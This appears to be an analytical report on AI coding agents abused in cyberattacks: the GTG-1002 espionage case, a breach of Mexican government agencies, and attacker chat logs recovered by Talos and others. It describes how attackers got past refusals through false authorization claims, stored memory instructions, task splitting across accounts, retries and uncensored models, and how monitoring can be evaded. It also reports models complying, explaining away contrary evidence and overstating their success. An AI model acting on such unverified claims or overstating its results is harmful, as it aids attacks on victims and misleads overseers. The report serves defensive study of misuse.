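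The investigation lasted ten days. Investigators could identify only some of the accounts from the first alarm, so they had to find the rest and work out whom the group had attacked. They used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Accounts not yet connected to the group could presumably keep operating in the meantime. Establishing the full extent of the campaign may have taken up to 24 days from the first confirmed attack.

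At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had used a hidden network, split the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. Magaziner thought that a request for help in finding vulnerabilities should trigger an immediate flag. Such a rule would have caught GTG-1002, but it would also flag every company that uses a model to check its own systems.

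### Why one flag says little about an account

When a filter scores each part of a split task separately, each part looks like a routine job, such as listing the services on a machine, testing some passwords or summarizing a database. The attack becomes apparent when the requests are considered together, because the machine, the passwords and the database all belong to a company that never agreed to the work. Anthropic's exchange classifier solved a small version of this problem by evaluating a question and its answer together. Detecting an attack spread over days and accounts requires the same approach on a much larger scale.

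Even so, the parts of an attack may look slightly more suspicious than ordinary work. An invented example shows how much a developer can do with a slight difference. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the requests from a malicious account and 1% of those from a normal one, and that each request is an independent draw. If the classifier flags a fraction *q* of an account's requests, the chance that the account has at least one flag after *n* requests is

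1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

After 50 requests, the chance that an account has been flagged is about 64% if it is malicious and 39% if it is normal. A flagged account is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to be malicious as an account picked at random. If 1,000 accounts in a million are malicious, the classifier will flag about 640 of them, along with about 395,000 normal accounts. Nobody can investigate that many accounts, and doing so would still miss the 360 or so malicious accounts that were not flagged.

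As requests accumulate, a single flag becomes even less informative because everyone eventually gets one, but the number of flags becomes more informative.

| Requests per account | Malicious accounts with at least one flag | Normal accounts with at least one flag | Average number of flags (malicious / normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 1 / 0.5 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 10 / 5 |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100 / 50 |

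Once each account has made 5,000 requests, a developer could investigate every account with at least 75 flags. That would catch over 99% of the malicious accounts and fewer than one in 1,000 of the normal ones. The classifier is the same as before, and the improvement comes from counting each account's flags instead of checking whether it was ever flagged.

An attacker can undo this by dividing the work among accounts as well as requests. If the 5,000 malicious requests come from 100 accounts, each account makes 50 and has one flag on average, which puts the attacker back in the top row of the table. The 100 flags still exist, but they only stand out to someone who knows the accounts belong together. GTG-1002 used many accounts and hid the network connections that might have linked them, so finding those links was a large part of the investigation.

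Real flags aren't statistically independent, and a simple count of them would put honest penetration testers at the top of the list. Reviewers also need to look at what the flagged requests have in common, such as whether one account repeatedly scans an organization, copies its customer records, and then starts on the next. Task splitting also appears in chat logs recovered from attackers' computers, so it isn't limited to well-funded spies.

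### Did the first case help with the second?

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic knew that someone had posed as an authorized tester to get Claude Code to attack real victims. That knowledge did not help Claude detect the lie in September, when a different group successfully used much the same story on Claude Code. The measures Anthropic listed after the extortion case were bans, shared indicators and new ways of detecting such activity. It announced no change to how the model responds to a claim of authorization, perhaps because such a change would also have affected real testers.

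The classifier that Anthropic started developing after GTG-2002 may have helped it detect GTG-1002. An automated system caught GTG-1002 within two weeks, whereas GTG-2002 had been active for about a month at the time of the August report's count. But Anthropic has never said that the new classifier raised the alarm, and it may not have been running in time. The August report says the company had begun developing it, while Anthropic (2025), a post summarizing the same findings, says the company had developed one. The first confirmed attacks by GTG-1002 came only days or weeks later. GTG-1002 was also easier to notice in one respect, because its framework sent thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, the shorter delay is weak evidence of better defenses.

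The measures Anthropic took after the second case fit that case more closely. It improved its cyber classifiers again, began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks, and started developing techniques for investigating large operations spread over many accounts. It also shared its findings with other leading AI developers. The August classifier was for "this type of activity", meaning the extortion case, and a detector built around one criminal's behavior could easily miss spies who demand no ransom and keep each request small. The work on distributed operations addresses a weakness that the first case had not exposed.

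### The dispute over the November report

Many security researchers doubted the November report, complaining most often that they couldn't check it. Companies that investigate break-ins usually publish indicators that other defenders can use to search their own networks for the same intruder, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" for anyone wanting to act on it. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Others dismissed it as marketing, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), and the site got no answer to its own request for technical information.

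Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had partly answered the question about human involvement by reporting four to six human decisions, and the one about reliability by describing Claude's false reports. It had not given an error rate or any basis for comparing Claude with ordinary attack software. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected some potential victims, but everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

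Others doubted the claim of autonomy. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. The 90% figure was an estimate of the model's share of the work, not its success rate, and the attackers also got plenty of nonsense. But Tentler had reason to be suspicious of an extraordinary result that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce.

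One piece of evidence for autonomy was also wrong. Anthropic's post originally stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake mattered because Anthropic had offered the speed as proof that an autonomous model was at work. Several requests a second is still faster than a person could type, which shows automation, but a simple scanning program can work faster than that, so the speed doesn't show that the model was making the decisions. Anthropic also argued that Claude took in far more data than it produced, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. This is better evidence, but only Anthropic has the records behind it.

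The critics and Anthropic largely agree that the techniques were not new. Beaumont pointed out that they were standard and that existing security products could detect them, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new ones. Anthropic's claim to a first was about how much of the attack a model had carried out, so the use of old techniques doesn't contradict it. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if only a handful of about 30 attempts succeeded, and whether people working by hand would have done better. No one has published a comparison. A low success rate might still suit an attacker who can try 30 targets with the staff it once needed for a few, but that depends on the ten-person estimate, which also comes from Anthropic.

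Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the attackers' choice of tool strange. Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and using Claude exposed their work to a company with a large team looking for such misuse. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Claude may also have been better at the work than anything else they had, which is how Graham explained the choice. Neither explanation rules out Chinese sponsorship, but outsiders have not seen the technical evidence for it. In September 2026, Anthropic described the campaign's state sponsorship as "suspected".

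### What has come out since

Independent tests make the claim of autonomy more believable, but they don't confirm it in this case. At the same hearing where Graham testified, the security investor Michael Coates cited new Stanford research in which an autonomous agent tested a live network alongside ten professionals. The agent outperformed nine of them, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. An agent can evidently do much of a tester's job, but it is wrong often enough that someone has to check its findings.

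Anthropic's later reporting partly answers the complaint about evidence. Its September 2026 misuse report includes indicators that security teams can use, and experts largely applauded it, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. One campaign in the report overlaps with an investigation Microsoft published two months earlier, so readers have a second source for some of the attackers' methods. GTG-1002 has had no such public confirmation.

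The new report also suggests that the 2025 campaign was not a one-off. Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to individuals. In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what to take, much as GTG-1002's operators had. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours. These are still one company's accounts of its own users, but they describe many unrelated groups, so a misreading of one unusual campaign can't explain them all. The framework that Klein described as the hardest thing to build is also no longer much of an obstacle, because free software now reproduces much of it.

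## The Mexican government breach and the refusals that gave way

Between December 2025 and early 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican public bodies and copy government records. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found logs of the conversations, which the attacker had left accessible to outsiders. As a result, more is known about Claude's refusals in this campaign than in the earlier GTG-1002 campaign, where Anthropic has not published how Claude responded when the operators first asked it for help. Gambit outlined the Mexican campaign in late February 2026 and published a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, in April. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Gambit and from statements that the AI companies and Mexican agencies gave to journalists.

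### What the models did

The attacker started with the federal tax authority (Paganini, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, 2026). According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's list of victims also included the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Claude looked for weaknesses in their networks, wrote programs to exploit them and worked out how to automate the theft. Gambit found evidence that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities.

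The attacker seemed to want government employees' identities above all. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attacker asked Claude where else such identities might be stored, which suggests some of the targets were found by chance. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker also tried to get the private keys used for Mexico's official electronic signature, which could let a thief sign documents in someone else's name. In February, Gambit didn't know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the identities.

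In its April report, Gambit counted 1,088 logged prompts in 34 sessions, which led AI to run 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the victims' computers. This is close to Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work for GTG-1002, but Gambit's figure is a share of commands rather than of all the work, and the attacker still gave more than a thousand instructions. GTG-1002's operators apparently left Claude alone for hours at a time, so the person behind the Mexican campaign was probably much more closely involved.

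The attacker used GPT-4.1 mostly to analyze the data Claude had collected. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a 17,550-line program that sent data from 305 internal servers to the OpenAI model and produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker then gave to Claude. However, the AI could not get from the ordinary computer networks into the systems that control physical equipment, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems*.

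### Forty minutes

The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, asked it to act as an elite hacker, and claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty. The story was plausible, since government agencies run such programs. The attacker asked for a penetration test of the tax authority and added rules for the work, including deleting logs and command history. Claude replied that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," according to a transcript that Gambit provided. It added that a genuine bounty hunter doesn't need to hide anything and has to document the work to report it.

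Claude couldn't confirm that the attacker had permission, but it noticed that the instructions didn't fit the story. It had gone along with a similar contradiction in the 2025 extortion case. This time it objected, which revealed to the attacker which part of the request had looked suspicious. Explaining a refusal helps honest users fix a badly worded request, but dishonest users can use the explanation in the same way.

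The attacker stopped arguing with Claude and gave it a detailed playbook for the operation, which Gambit says got past the model's guardrails. According to Thomson Reuters, Claude hadn't written the malicious manual, but the result was the same as if it had. SC Media attributes the bypass to prompts written from the perspective of authorized security research. Both accounts may be right, since a playbook can be written from that perspective. Gambit found that the attacker needed only 40 minutes to get past the guardrails.

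Claude still didn't comply with every request after that. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that it "refused or resisted certain requests" throughout the campaign, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to make specific tools. Anthropic also said that Claude had occasionally refused during the attack.

Occasional refusals hardly slow an attacker who can go around them. Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of requests at random, and the attacker retries each refused request until it works. To get *n* useful answers, the attacker needs on average

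*n* / (1 − *r*)

attempts. If the model refuses 10% of the time, 1,000 answers take about 1,111 attempts. If it refuses half the time, they take 2,000, which is annoying but affordable for someone stealing a country's tax records. A refusal costs the attacker more when it covers something essential that they can't get elsewhere. The Mexican attacker had a second company's model to turn to, and did so when Claude ran into problems.

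### Why one conversation is a weak place to refuse

A refusal delays a user by a minute or so. They can reword the request or open a new conversation, where the model normally has no record of the refusal. With a coding agent, they can also change the standing instructions. Programmers use these to explain how a project is organized and how they want things done, so it is useful for agents to follow them. But an attacker who finds instructions that work can reuse them in every later session.

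The arithmetic of repeated attempts favors the attacker. If the model refuses each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *r*^*n*

| Share of attempts the model refuses | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 40 attempts | In 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 5% | 33% | 98% |
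| 99.9% | 0.5% | 4% | 33% |

The Mexican attacker needed 40 minutes, which is enough time for 40 attempts at one a minute. If a model had a 99% chance of refusing each attempt, at least one of the 40 would still succeed about a third of the time. OpenAI's test that allows a set number of attempts is therefore more relevant to a case like this.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better, in which case the table understates their chances. But a model that recognizes what the user is after may refuse every version for the same reason, and then trying again gains little. The attacker's first request in the Mexican breach failed because it included deleting logs, a detail the attacker could drop or disguise without giving up the goal of breaking into the tax authority's systems. A refusal based on that goal would have been harder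 to get around, but a hired tester would have had the same goal.

Developers can detect some attackers by counting refusals. Anthropic's representative said the hacker had continuously probed Claude until a jailbreak worked, so the company's records presumably contained a run of refused requests from the same user, which account-level monitoring could have detected. If a developer suspended accounts after five refused attempts at what looked like the same attack, a model that refused 99% of attempts would refuse all five 95% of the time, according to the table. The rule would also suspend honest testers who reword a request because the model misunderstood it. A suspended attacker could open another account, although that takes more effort than opening another conversation.

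### An outside firm finds the logs

Gambit's researchers discovered the campaign while testing new ways to observe hackers online. They found publicly available evidence of several active or recent attacks, and one set of evidence contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

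That sequence suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring had not stopped the attacker, although it may have raised alarms that the company hasn't disclosed. The Mexican campaign lasted at least a month, whereas GTG-1002 set off an alarm within two weeks. Request volume may explain part of the difference. If the Mexican attacker sent the 1,088 prompts over about seven weeks, that was roughly 22 a day, far fewer than GTG-1002 sent and a normal number for a programmer using a coding agent.

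A developer can monitor every account on its service, including those of attackers who make no mistakes, and can ban the ones being misused. Account records can also reveal a lot about the people involved. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic traced one espionage group to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of its operators as undergraduates. Gambit has not tied the Mexican campaign to any known group, and said only that it didn't believe a foreign government was behind it. But the material Gambit recovered covered both companies' models and what the attacker did with their output, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have seen from its own records. Outsiders usually discover an attack after much of the damage is done, and they have to persuade the developer to ban the accounts.

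They also depend on attackers being careless. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another group that used AI to attack Mexican organizations. The group had left its server open to the internet, with its scripts and prompt history visible. Unit 42 concluded that such lapses remain the most reliable way to track inexperienced attackers who use AI to work faster. Unit 42 cites Gambit's report, but the break-in it studied took place later, in April 2026, so its findings support the general pattern but don't confirm the earlier theft.

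Other firms have reported similar campaigns. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, used the contents of the operator's server to reconstruct attacks on hundreds of online shops. In October, the firm Straiker reported that the group CyberCartel had used Claude and xAI's Grok against more than 400 banks in Latin America, according to Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026). A tip from outside researchers also reportedly led Anthropic to a Central African radio operation.

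Nobody has published what share of the abuse outsiders find before developers do. Anthropic says its automated safeguards and its own investigators identified the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but some of those investigations could have begun with an outside tip. Firms like Gambit find careless attackers and developers find those whose use of a model stands out, so someone who secures their server and keeps their requests at an ordinary pace might escape both.

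### What the AI companies said

Anthropic's representative told reporters that the company feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that it can learn from them, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. New training examples may make Claude refuse more firmly, while a probe can still react after Claude has accepted a false story, though it has no more information than Claude about whether the tax authority agreed to a test.

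Anthropic has since described broader blocking in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. By default, the safeguards block mass data exfiltration, the copying of large amounts of data out of a network. This could have interrupted the last stage of the Mexican campaign even after the refusals had failed, if the system had recognized the copying as theft. Genuine bug-bounty hunters can now apply to Anthropic for verified access instead of relying on a claim made in conversation.

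OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to use its models to violate its policies, and that its tools had refused to comply. It banned the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, in which ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through the networks, which credentials were needed, and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI may have meant only the attempts it had recognized as violations. A request to summarize information about a server looks much like a system administrator's routine work, so the thousands of reports could have escaped notice, but advice on the risk of detection would have been harder to miss. Either OpenAI's statement covers only part of what happened, or Gambit overstated how much ChatGPT helped the attacker.

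### Denials and conflicting counts

No Mexican agency has publicly confirmed Gambit's account of its own systems. The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorized access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached and said the attack had affected only federal networks. The tax authority did not immediately comment, but SC Media reports that it too dismissed the breach. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025), published on December 30, covers an earlier, separate denial by the tax authority about an invoicing app and the alleged sale of 120,000 digital tax receipts. Officials also said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but did not make clear whether these were related to the Claude campaign.

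Accounts of the campaign all rely on Gambit but differ on some basic facts. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a lone attacker, while Live Science describes a small group.

| Account | Dates | Public bodies | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | From December, for roughly a month | Eight named | One unknown user |
| Paganini | From December, for about a month | 10, plus a financial institution | Several |
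| SC Media | December to February | Nine | One |
| Live Science | December to mid-February | Nine | A small group |
| OODA Loop | December to February | At least nine | A small group |

The longer dates and the count of nine come from coverage of the April report, so Gambit probably revised its findings as it worked through the logs. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* puts the start in late December, which would make the campaign about seven weeks long. Live Science gives two and a half months, which is possible only if the campaign began at the start of December. The number of people involved matters for judging how much AI helped, but it is hard to tell from prompt logs whether one person or several were typing.

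The most quoted figure, 195 million taxpayer records, exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so the records can't all belong to different living residents. The total may include companies, people who have died, and duplicates. In February, Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Even if all of it were taxpayer records, each would average under 800 bytes, enough for a name, an address and some tax details but not for a full tax return, unless the files were compressed. Live Science also quotes Gambit's counts of 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property owners. It gives 295 civil records, such as births and marriages, which looks like a misprint for a much larger number.

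Gambit sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the case. It released its February findings when it announced that it had raised $61 million from investors. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), a post published with the findings, uses recent attacks to argue that investment in prevention no longer keeps intruders out. Gambit's commercial interest doesn't make its evidence false, and the agencies have their own reasons to deny a breach. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans support Gambit's claim that the attacker used their models, but they are weaker evidence for how much the attacker stole, because neither company has publicly confirmed the number of victims or records.

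The alleged thefts are hard to verify partly because the logs include Claude's own descriptions of its success, which it had often overstated when GTG-1002 used it. In the later investigation of attacks on online shops, Sela listed the kinds of evidence separately: stolen data found on the attacker's server, break-ins that Gambit verified on the victims' websites, and logs that included the AI's claims. A similar breakdown for each Mexican agency would show which alleged thefts are supported by recovered files and which are supported only by Claude's claims.

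## Chat logs recovered from attackers' computers

Coding agents keep a record of each session on the computer they run on. In 2026, several groups of security researchers recovered such records from people who had used the agents for crime. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence team, published the broadest study on August 4. Its researchers read prompt logs from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding assistant Cursor. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed the material online by mistake.

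Talos found its cases without relying on the developers, so the cases may include users whom no AI company had noticed. The logs show what people wrote after a refusal. Some logs came with the tools the model had built, so the researchers could check the quality of its work. The logs also cover models with no safeguards, whose makers may have no record of the abuse.

Two narrower collections help check the findings. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had broken into and used as a base. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up the machine. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) reports on 28 conversations between a ransomware gang called Aur0ra and Cursor's agent, which was running Claude Sonnet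 4.5. Gambit Security found those logs on a server the gang had left exposed, and Reuters independently read parts of them.

### "I'm allowed to do this"

Talos found that most of the attackers needed no technical trick. Usually they just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos saw this on every platform it studied, and saw no attackers use sophisticated encoding to hide requests from a model's safeguards.

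Many users said they owned the target. One Portuguese-speaking operator's 64 sessions covered Brazilian shops and healthcare sites. This operator sometimes wrote only that a site or server was theirs, and the model then attacked its passwords. In one job, the agent tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked.

Others claimed to be working on a bug bounty or playing capture the flag, a contest in which people break into systems set up for the purpose. A Chinese-speaking user repeatedly described their work as such a contest, but the targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream from surveillance cameras. Over two sessions, the agent took more than 4,200 actions, found recordings that could be watched without an account, and then built a player for them.

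Some users stored the claim so that they didn't have to repeat it. Many AI products have a memory, which carries facts about a user from one session to the next. A Russian-speaking fraudster used this memory to tell the model that they were a penetration tester, that every target was approved in advance, and that it should not question their intentions. Each new session started with those statements already in place. The 2025 extortionist had done much the same with a file of standing instructions.

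Agents also store a more ordinary kind of permission. They normally ask before running a risky command, but a user can approve certain commands in advance to avoid interruptions. A French-speaking operator who stole passwords and access keys had approved 121 types of command. Honest programmers use the same setting, and it is not evidence that a target's owner has agreed to anything.

Attackers also split tasks, most fully in a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators gave more than a dozen agents narrow roles and wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack. No agent received the whole objective, much as GTG-1002's copies of Claude each received a small technical job. Hephaestus ran for several months and broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign that the models had objected.

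### Why models believe it

The Aur0ra logs include some of the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. Satter quotes one passage: "This is a test environment, so it is legal." The inference is sound if the premise is true, but the premise came from the attacker, and the model did not consider whether to believe it.

Most people who tell a model they do security work are telling the truth. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) points out that thousands of security professionals describe their work every day in the same words the attacker used. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

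A user's claim to have permission becomes poor evidence of honesty once attackers learn that it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1,000 requests for a security test and that 50 come from attackers. Half of the honest testers mention that they have permission, and 90% of the attackers say they have it, because they expect to need the claim.

| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
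|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that claim permission | 475 | 45 | 8.7% |
| Requests that don't | 475 | 5 | 1.0% |

A model that helped only the people who claimed permission would be choosing the riskier group. In general,

odds of malice after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make it / share of honest users who make it)

If attackers and legitimate users make the claim equally often, it doesn't help the model tell them apart. Nobody has published how often each group makes it, but the logs suggest that attackers do so often. A claim is more useful if it is hard to fake or if the model can compare it with other information it has.

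### The bulk-mail case

In one case that Talos studied, the model could have made such a comparison. A user had it build a system to find out which of tens of millions of email addresses were still active. The system sent a real message to each address and recorded whether it arrived. The message looked like a routine notice from a website called Tubely about a change to its privacy policy or to the recipient's account.

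The user asked whether this was legal. The model answered that a company may clean up its own sign-up list, but that these addresses seemed to come from elsewhere. One set held 20 million records under the name of BigBasket, an Indian online grocer. BigBasket's customers had not signed up to Tubely, so a notice about their "account" implied a relationship that might not exist, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

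The user disputed the law. The model conceded some points but kept its main objection, that US law forbids deceptive headers in commercial email and that most of these people might have no Tubely account. The user then said that Tubely once had about 50 million users. The model reversed its position, describing the recipients as Tubely users and the subject lines as "completely accurate", and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates".

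The files still carried the names of other businesses. The model explained this away without being asked, suggesting that an internal team had picked those names for batches of exported data. The user had never said so, and elsewhere had described the sets of data as separate audiences, such as shoppers and gamers.

The model had just used the file names as evidence against the plan. Developers could reasonably train a model to check a new claim against the information it already has, which is easier than verifying ownership. But the case also shows how such a check can fail, because the model used its reasoning to explain away the evidence against the claim.

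The claim also didn't answer the model's objection. The model had first asked whether the recipients had signed up, but it accepted an answer about how many there were. Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had copied its users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never joined. Tubely may therefore have held a great many addresses, as the user said, without the consent of the people they belonged to.

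The model later drafted a campaign for a mobile game that played on a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and made unsupported claims about how many people had joined. This was closer to spam than to a break-in. Talos could not confirm that anyone sent it, so the harm is uncertain.

### Refusals that held, and refusals that came late

Models sometimes insisted on proof of authorization. When an apparent novice asked a model to test one company's systems, it replied that testing them without authorization would break US computer-crime law. It asked for the address of a bug-bounty program or a written description of what the owner allowed. In another conversation, a model agreed to confirm weaknesses by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, even for a bug bounty.

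The second response is harder to get around with a false story or a forged document, because a limit on what the model will do to a live system applies whether or not the user is lying. The limit also hinders honest testers, since some owners want them to go further than it allows.

The same person could get very different responses from one conversation to the next. The model refused to help the Portuguese-speaking operator run an exploit against a live website unless they had written authorization, and it also refused to make a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. At other times, it helped after the operator briefly claimed to own the site. The operator acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the target, and password attacks on that server followed later. Talos doesn't identify which model version gave each answer, so it is hard to tell whether the differences came from the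 model, the wording or chance.

According to Eyal Sela of Gambit, Cursor's agent refused Aur0ra's hackers a handful of times, and the hackers almost always got past the refusal by starting a new conversation and insisting that the hack was a test.

OALABS offers the only count of refusals in these studies. Its logs contain ten policy violations, meaning requests that the system blocked as forbidden, nine involving Claude Opus 4.5 and one involving OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is a rate below 1%, but the figure is rough because the session total may include harmless sessions by a software developer who had used the same copy of Claude before the attacker did. Excluding those sessions would make the rate higher. The count may also miss some objections that models made in ordinary replies.

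Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. Help Net Security reports that the models often correctly identified these requests as unlikely to be part of a security test. They could therefore detect when a request no longer fitted the story, which Claude apparently failed to do in the 2025 extortion case. Yet the attacker eventually got suggestions, including extortion and selling access to the victims' networks. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by how much money their data might bring in and titled the result "Goldmine".

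That refusal came after the break-ins had happened. The Talos study describes another late refusal, to a user who wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The user said they were testing protection for their home network, and the model built the basic tools. It objected when the user began to complain about connections from Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which they seemed to control, and it kept objecting while the user insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines.

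That refusal came too late to keep the tools from the user, but it made them harder to fix. The user understood little of the code and needed the model to repair it, and each repair now required another round of persuasion. A more capable programmer would have taken the working parts and finished the rest without the model.

### Moving to an uncensored model

A Spanish-speaking attacker set up an AI agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and asked it to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. The model refused, and kept refusing while the attacker spent a long time trying to change its answer. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, one that lacks the usual training to refuse.

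The new model did the work quickly. The attacker gave the agent a method and a list of targets and let it run by itself. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which contained records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

The first model's safeguard worked as intended, but it protected the apps' users only during the delay. If an uncensored model can already do a task, stronger safeguards on another model mainly affect which one the attacker uses. For harder tasks, the difference in ability between the two models matters, but Talos doesn't name either model, so readers can't tell from this case how large that difference was.

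An attacker may also pick an older model from a company that does enforce its rules. Sysdig, a security company, summarized another Gambit investigation, in which a suspected member of the ransomware operation The Gentlemen used Claude Code against at least six organizations. The attacker ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, "likely to avoid tighter safety guardrails" on the most advanced models. That motive is a guess, and the attacker may have found Sonnet cheaper or good enough.

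OALABS likewise thought the models' age might have made them more likely to help the attacker. It added that less restrictive models, such as the Chinese model Kimi, could probably do the same work. A developer can retire an old model or put new filters in front of it, but can't do either to a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

### How much skill still matters

Talos concluded that an attacker's own skill largely determined what they got out of AI. Novices ended up with working tools that did little and that they couldn't improve. Experts built things that Talos called "astonishing", including pipelines for finding previously unknown software flaws.

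Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson in its September 2026 misuse report, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It described individuals sustaining campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken a team of specialists. It also found that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

The OALABS logs lend some support to both, because AI made up for the attacker's lack of technical skill in breaking in but helped less with his judgment about the rest of the operation. He often gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this", and it researched the target, found a way in and collected the data. He breached at least 14 companies this way. But the logs don't show that he made any money, and he was careless enough to ask Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it.

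In other cases, much of the work still went wrong. The bulk-mail user knew the email business well but was a weak programmer, and had the model build nearly all of the system. Throughout the recorded period, the system's messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity, and Gmail began to limit their delivery. The user kept catching implausible statistics, and much of the model's work was repairing faults it had introduced.

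Aur0ra's hackers were able to break into companies, and Sela estimated that Cursor's AI "probably" made them 30 to 50% faster. Even so, most of the commands failed to achieve their aim on the first attempt, and some never succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026).

A low success rate matters less to a thief who attacks at random and will take any working password than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. The French-speaking operator, whom Talos rated a novice-to-intermediate developer, had a list of 9,180 internet hosts that might have a recently disclosed flaw. The recovered files suggest that the operator got data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

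Talos's method also weakens its finding about skill. The researchers judged each person's ability from the prompts, files and tools they recovered, without a separate measure such as a work history or a test. They then found that able people had produced better tools. Some of that link exists because the tools were used to judge ability in the first place. A fairer comparison would rate people on work they did without AI and then look at what they achieved with it.

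### How far the logs can be trusted

Like Gambit's discoveries, the Talos study probably misses the more careful attackers. That could bias the results in either direction, because a careful attacker might need fewer tricks to get help or might be better at using them.

The recovered logs also overrepresent safeguards that failed. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a crime, 900 give up at the first refusal, and 100 talk their way past it. The 100 leave months of sessions, tools and stolen data for researchers to notice and write about, while the 900 leave only a few lines of text. The claim that "most actors" got the model to comply could then be true of the collected logs but not of everyone who tried. Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected, how many requests they contained or what share the models refused, so readers can't correct for this bias.

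Logs on a user's computer also give only a partial view of the safeguards. They record the conversation and any visible block, but not whether a classifier silently flagged the account or an investigator later closed it. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers often got past refusals, but weak evidence about how well the monitoring worked.

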